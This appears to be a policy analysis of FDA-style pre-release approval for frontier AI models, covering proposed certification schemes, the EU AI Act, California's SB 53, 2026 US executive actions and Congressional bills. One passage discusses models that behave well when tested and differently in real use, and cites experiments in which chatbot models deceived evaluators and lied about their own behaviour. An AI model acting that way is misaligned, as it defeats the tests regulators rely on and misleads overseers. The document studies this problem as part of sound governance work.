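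The risks of AI are also less familiar. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have established ways of measuring it. With AI, experts may be able to name a harm but not assign it a probability. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this situation from ordinary risk. Experts may also fail to imagine a harm at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming with financial stress tests before 2008, which did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

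"Safe before sale" identifies this mismatch and the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions as perhaps the most important obstacles, but it does not rule out approval. The conditions that make approval work for drugs took decades to develop, and the high cost of training advanced models may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and designs a process for an imaginary Federal AI Administration, based mainly on how the US certifies aircraft. A company first reports how much computing power it plans to use. If this is above a threshold, the company needs authorisation to train the model. To get it, the company must predict the model's abilities at several points during training and show that its data centres are secure. The regulator could pause the run if the model performed far better than predicted.

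While training continues, the company and the regulator draw up a list of safety requirements and a plan for testing each one. The regulator must accept both documents, along with the final model, before the formal tests begin. It then repeats a sample of the company's tests. If satisfied, it issues a card stating the conditions under which the company may deploy the model.

*Certified Safe* grades 12 difficulties with this plan and calls five of them deep, meaning that approval can't succeed without significant further work on them. Three of the five are that a company might secretly use an uncertified model or substitute one for the model it had certified, that the computing threshold will become outdated, and that delays might cost the US its lead in AI. The other two are writing a complete list of safety requirements and showing that a model meets them. Aviation has thousands of precise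 rules, including one that requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. AI has no such list, and Carpenter and Ezell raise much the same objection. The two works differ on how promising approval is, but both treat better tests as necessary for it.

### Whether tests can supply the evidence

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 study of evaluations ranked exploring risks as the most practical use of tests at the time, followed by investigating a particular model or company, and then licensing. This is awkward for "Safe before sale", because its approval gates would eventually depend on using tests for licensing, but it supports the plan to begin with exploratory evidence.

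The study found that good test results could be misleading. A developer might train its model on the test questions or choose favourable tests. Even a small change to a product after testing could alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. The Institute suggested that regulators keep some tests confidential to make cheating harder.

Keeping tests confidential does not help if a model can recognise a test it has never seen. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. *Certified Safe* cites experiments, published the same year, in which chatbot models deceived evaluators and lied about their own behaviour. These experiments make it harder to trust a test that finds no problems, though they do not establish that models can tell a test from real use.

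More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because they would only measure more precisely how often a model misbehaves in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000 but, because it usually detects tests, in only one test task in 100,000. A regulator that ran 10,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of finding no misbehaviour, while the same number of real tasks would produce about ten failures.

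Tests can still give a regulator grounds to refuse approval, because a dangerous ability that shows up in a test is real. But some of the evidence that a model is safe has to come from other sources. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, although in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell considered it an open question whether this would reveal much about large models. A limited release is probably more useful, if the people with access use the model for ordinary work and not just for more testing. The regulator could then compare the model's behaviour in tests and in use, while relatively few people are exposed to it. Stein and Dunlop treated limited release as a temporary substitute for audits and sandboxes, but if models can recognise tests, there is a good case for making it a permanent step before approval.

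## Review of AI models before release in law and policy, 2024 to December 2026

As of December 2026, EU, Californian and US federal law did not require developers to get permission before releasing a foundation model, although in June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models of two leading companies within two weeks. The table compares three measures that governments have adopted, using five questions drawn from FDA practice. Many of the duties in these measures resemble recommendations in "Safe before sale", but other proposals of the time contained the same ideas, so this is not evidence that legislators used the paper.

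| Question | EU AI Act (most powerful models) | California's SB 53 | US order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show that a model is safe? | The developer, through its own tests and risk management | The developer, by publishing a safety framework and a report on each new model | Nobody |
| Can the government refuse release? | Not in advance, but it can later order restriction or withdrawal | No | No |
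| What information can it compel? | Documents, and access to the model for evaluation | Incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | None |
| What happens after release? | Incident reports, fines, possible recall | Incident reports, whistleblower protection, fines | Voluntary sharing of information about software flaws |
| Who pays? | Public budgets | Public budgets | Existing agency budgets |

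### The EU, California and the UK

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models must document their models, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models.

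These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act as adopted gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions, which is close to a third-party audit.

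The EU AI Act contains much of what Stein and Dunlop wanted on notice, documentation, incident reports and withdrawal, but it does not place the burden of proof on developers as the FDA does. A developer may release a model after doing its own assessment, and the Commission needs grounds to intervene. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can fully recall them. The Act does require makers of high-risk applications, such as hiring software, to complete a conformity assessment before sale, but in most cases they carry it out themselves.

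California came closer to controlling release in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure instead. TechBriefly (2025) lists its main parts as published safety documents, a channel for reporting severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whistleblower protections, and civil penalties that the attorney general enforces.

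The law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that *Certified Safe* had also suggested. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so the state is mostly enforcing standards that the companies wrote themselves. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's maximum for a company with revenue of €10 billion would be €300 million.

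*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This would demand much less of them than requiring approval before release. A published framework lets outsiders check whether a company kept its promises, but it doesn't help much if the promises were weak.

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, relying on developers to grant access voluntarily. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that voluntary access was not enough, and that testing should be part of a system with legal powers to obtain access to models and stop unsafe releases. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but gave it neither power. If it finds a serious problem before release, it still has to rely on the company to act.

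### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

In the US, the argument over approval restarted in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said that models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, that would require developers to prove their models safe and allow the government to refuse approval, but the order that followed did neither.

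*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a ceremony on 21 May to sign an order, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump said the order might get in the way of the US lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to pass on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Days earlier, by contrast, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

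Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed version allows 30. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), counts those 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, not from its public release. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

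Thirty days is short by FDA standards, even compared with 510(k) clearance. The scope is also narrower. A model that is bad at hacking could fall outside the review and still give dangerous help with biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part and that the order provides no new money for the work. It also warns that storing sensitive details about models would make federal systems a more attractive target for attackers.

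### Restrictions without a licensing law

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. In practice it removed the models from public access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. (A later version, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by December.)

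Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the company the go-ahead for a broad launch, which puts the wait at about 12 days.

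The Center, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. It argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat the request as optional. Two episodes do not amount to a system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But a company planning a launch would be unwise to ignore those episodes, so the government had in practice gained a say over release.

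The US review of AI models still lacked the other features that make FDA approval work. A company applying to the FDA knows roughly what evidence it must bring. The administration finalised its framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it. CBS News reported in September that the framework was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that even the range of models it covered was unclear. When the criteria are secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal is justified or arbitrary.

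Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. A small firm can't estimate the cost of complying with rules it cannot see.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would leave out some cheaper models with open weights. This would spare small developers a burden, and weaker models may not need the review. But exempting open models is a bad general rule, because they are the hardest to withdraw if reviewers have missed something.

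In late September the administration and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told the labs to report incidents.

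On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

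Stein and Dunlop asked for outside auditors, but an auditor whom the developer hires, and can presumably replace, is closer to the contractors they distrusted than to an independent third party. The auditors' independence will depend largely on whether they can publish their findings or send them directly to the government.

### Objections to FDA-style approval

Many of the objections raised in 2026 were aimed at the voluntary scheme, but they would apply more strongly to a mandatory one. The most obvious is delay. A model that finds software flaws helps people repair them, so withholding it leaves those flaws open for longer, and attackers may have other tools. The June order does not fully avoid this problem, because a company that used the whole 30-day window would keep the model from hospitals and power companies for those 30 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that organisations outside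 the chosen group of partners may be less prepared for new threats.

The usual reply is staged release, a form of structured access in which defenders get a model before the public does. This seems a good answer for cyber risks, because defenders can use the time to fix vulnerabilities. It is less convincing for biological risks, because hospitals may have no equivalent of a software patch that they can install in a month.

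Delay also depends on staffing. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six reviews would be under way at any time if each took 90 days, or about two if each took 30. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed release gate, says that the gate would be only as binding as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, allows. It suggests that because there are only about five leading labs, the government could run the tests itself, faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. This is encouraging for an approval requirement, provided Congress pays for the staff.

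Some opponents fear that review will let China catch up. RANE warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. A 12-day delay is unlikely to determine whether China catches up, but repeated delays of several months might matter. The objection is therefore a better argument for deadlines than against any review. Deadlines have their own drawback, though, if the finding about drugs approved just before FDA deadlines is right.

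Free speech is a more distinctive problem for AI, because a language model's product is text. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which may start with safety and extend to what the model is permitted to say. The Center for American Progress has much the same fear. It imagines an administration secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release, or giving one political party early access before an election. The two organisations are far apart politically, so the concern is probably not just partisan.

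US courts allow some licensing schemes that affect speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that such a scheme needs quick decisions and prompt access to a judge, and that the censor must carry the burden of proof. A rule about whether an AI model can help build a weapon would be easier to defend than one about the political views in its output. Still, the burden-of-proof requirement is hard to reconcile with the FDA's approach, whose main strength is that the company carries the burden. A court that treated a model's release as protected speech might not accept placing the burden on the company.

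Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing in June without a new law or an existing statutory power, and that courts would quickly have stopped it. Export controls still gave the government a way to restrict a model, but they were not written for judging whether a product is safe for Americans to use. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

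Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May that cancelling the order had left officials still making decisions about models, but through back channels and with no stable rules. They think an orderly voluntary review is worth its drawbacks, and the events of June support them at least on the danger of improvising.

### The bills before Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

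According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including those used for both the original training and later substantial modifications. The higher tiers depend on how much a developer has spent on AI over 36 months. A spending threshold is easy to check and spares small firms, but spending is only a rough guide to danger. Stein and Dunlop had suggested looking at how general a model is and how its developer distributes it.

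Trahan later produced a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Leaving those laws in place is a large change from July, and also from a Senate draft that combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described that draft in September.

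The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could end up with the power to stop a model but no agreed measure of what is safe enough, as Stein and Dunlop's regulator would have at the start.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill comes closest to what Hassett described because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, as under Trahan's bill. Their findings would probably be less reliable if developers could choose their evaluators, as companies seeking FDA approval choose the contractors that run their trials.

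The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, who published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and then a discussion draft. The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Stein and Dunlop's proposed gate does not cover internal use.

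The draft would require models to meet government standards and let the Commerce Secretary block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. FDA practice has no obvious counterpart to these powers, because the agency decides whether a product may be sold and does not limit how quickly an industry improves its products.

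Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three and consider timing its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Some of that delay is hard to avoid, because the regulator would first have to write standards and hire evaluators.

None of the proposals is law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which may help the two bills that have no Republican sponsor.

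### The FDA's idea of a confidential file

The FDA has approached foundation models through the applications built on them. In a 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, it raised the idea of a voluntary, confidential file that the developer of a foundation model could submit to the agency. Such a file could help because a company that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's model often does not know what data went into that model or how the developer tested it, and the developer may not want to tell a customer.

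The FDA has a way of handling trade secrets about drug ingredients that the AI Now Institute thought might be instructive for foundation models. A supplier sends the details to the agency in a master file, and the drug maker's application refers to that file. FDA staff read the file when they review the drug, but they do not approve it or show it to the drug maker. The supplier must tell the companies that rely on the file when it changes the contents.

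If a file for foundation models worked in the same way, the device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe, and the FDA could refuse the device but not the model. The duty to announce changes would be especially valuable, because a developer can update its model many times while a device built on it is on sale. If the file is voluntary, though, large AI companies may earn too little from medical devices to bother submitting one. Device makers could put some pressure on developers by choosing models that come with a file, but only if at least one suitable developer submits one.
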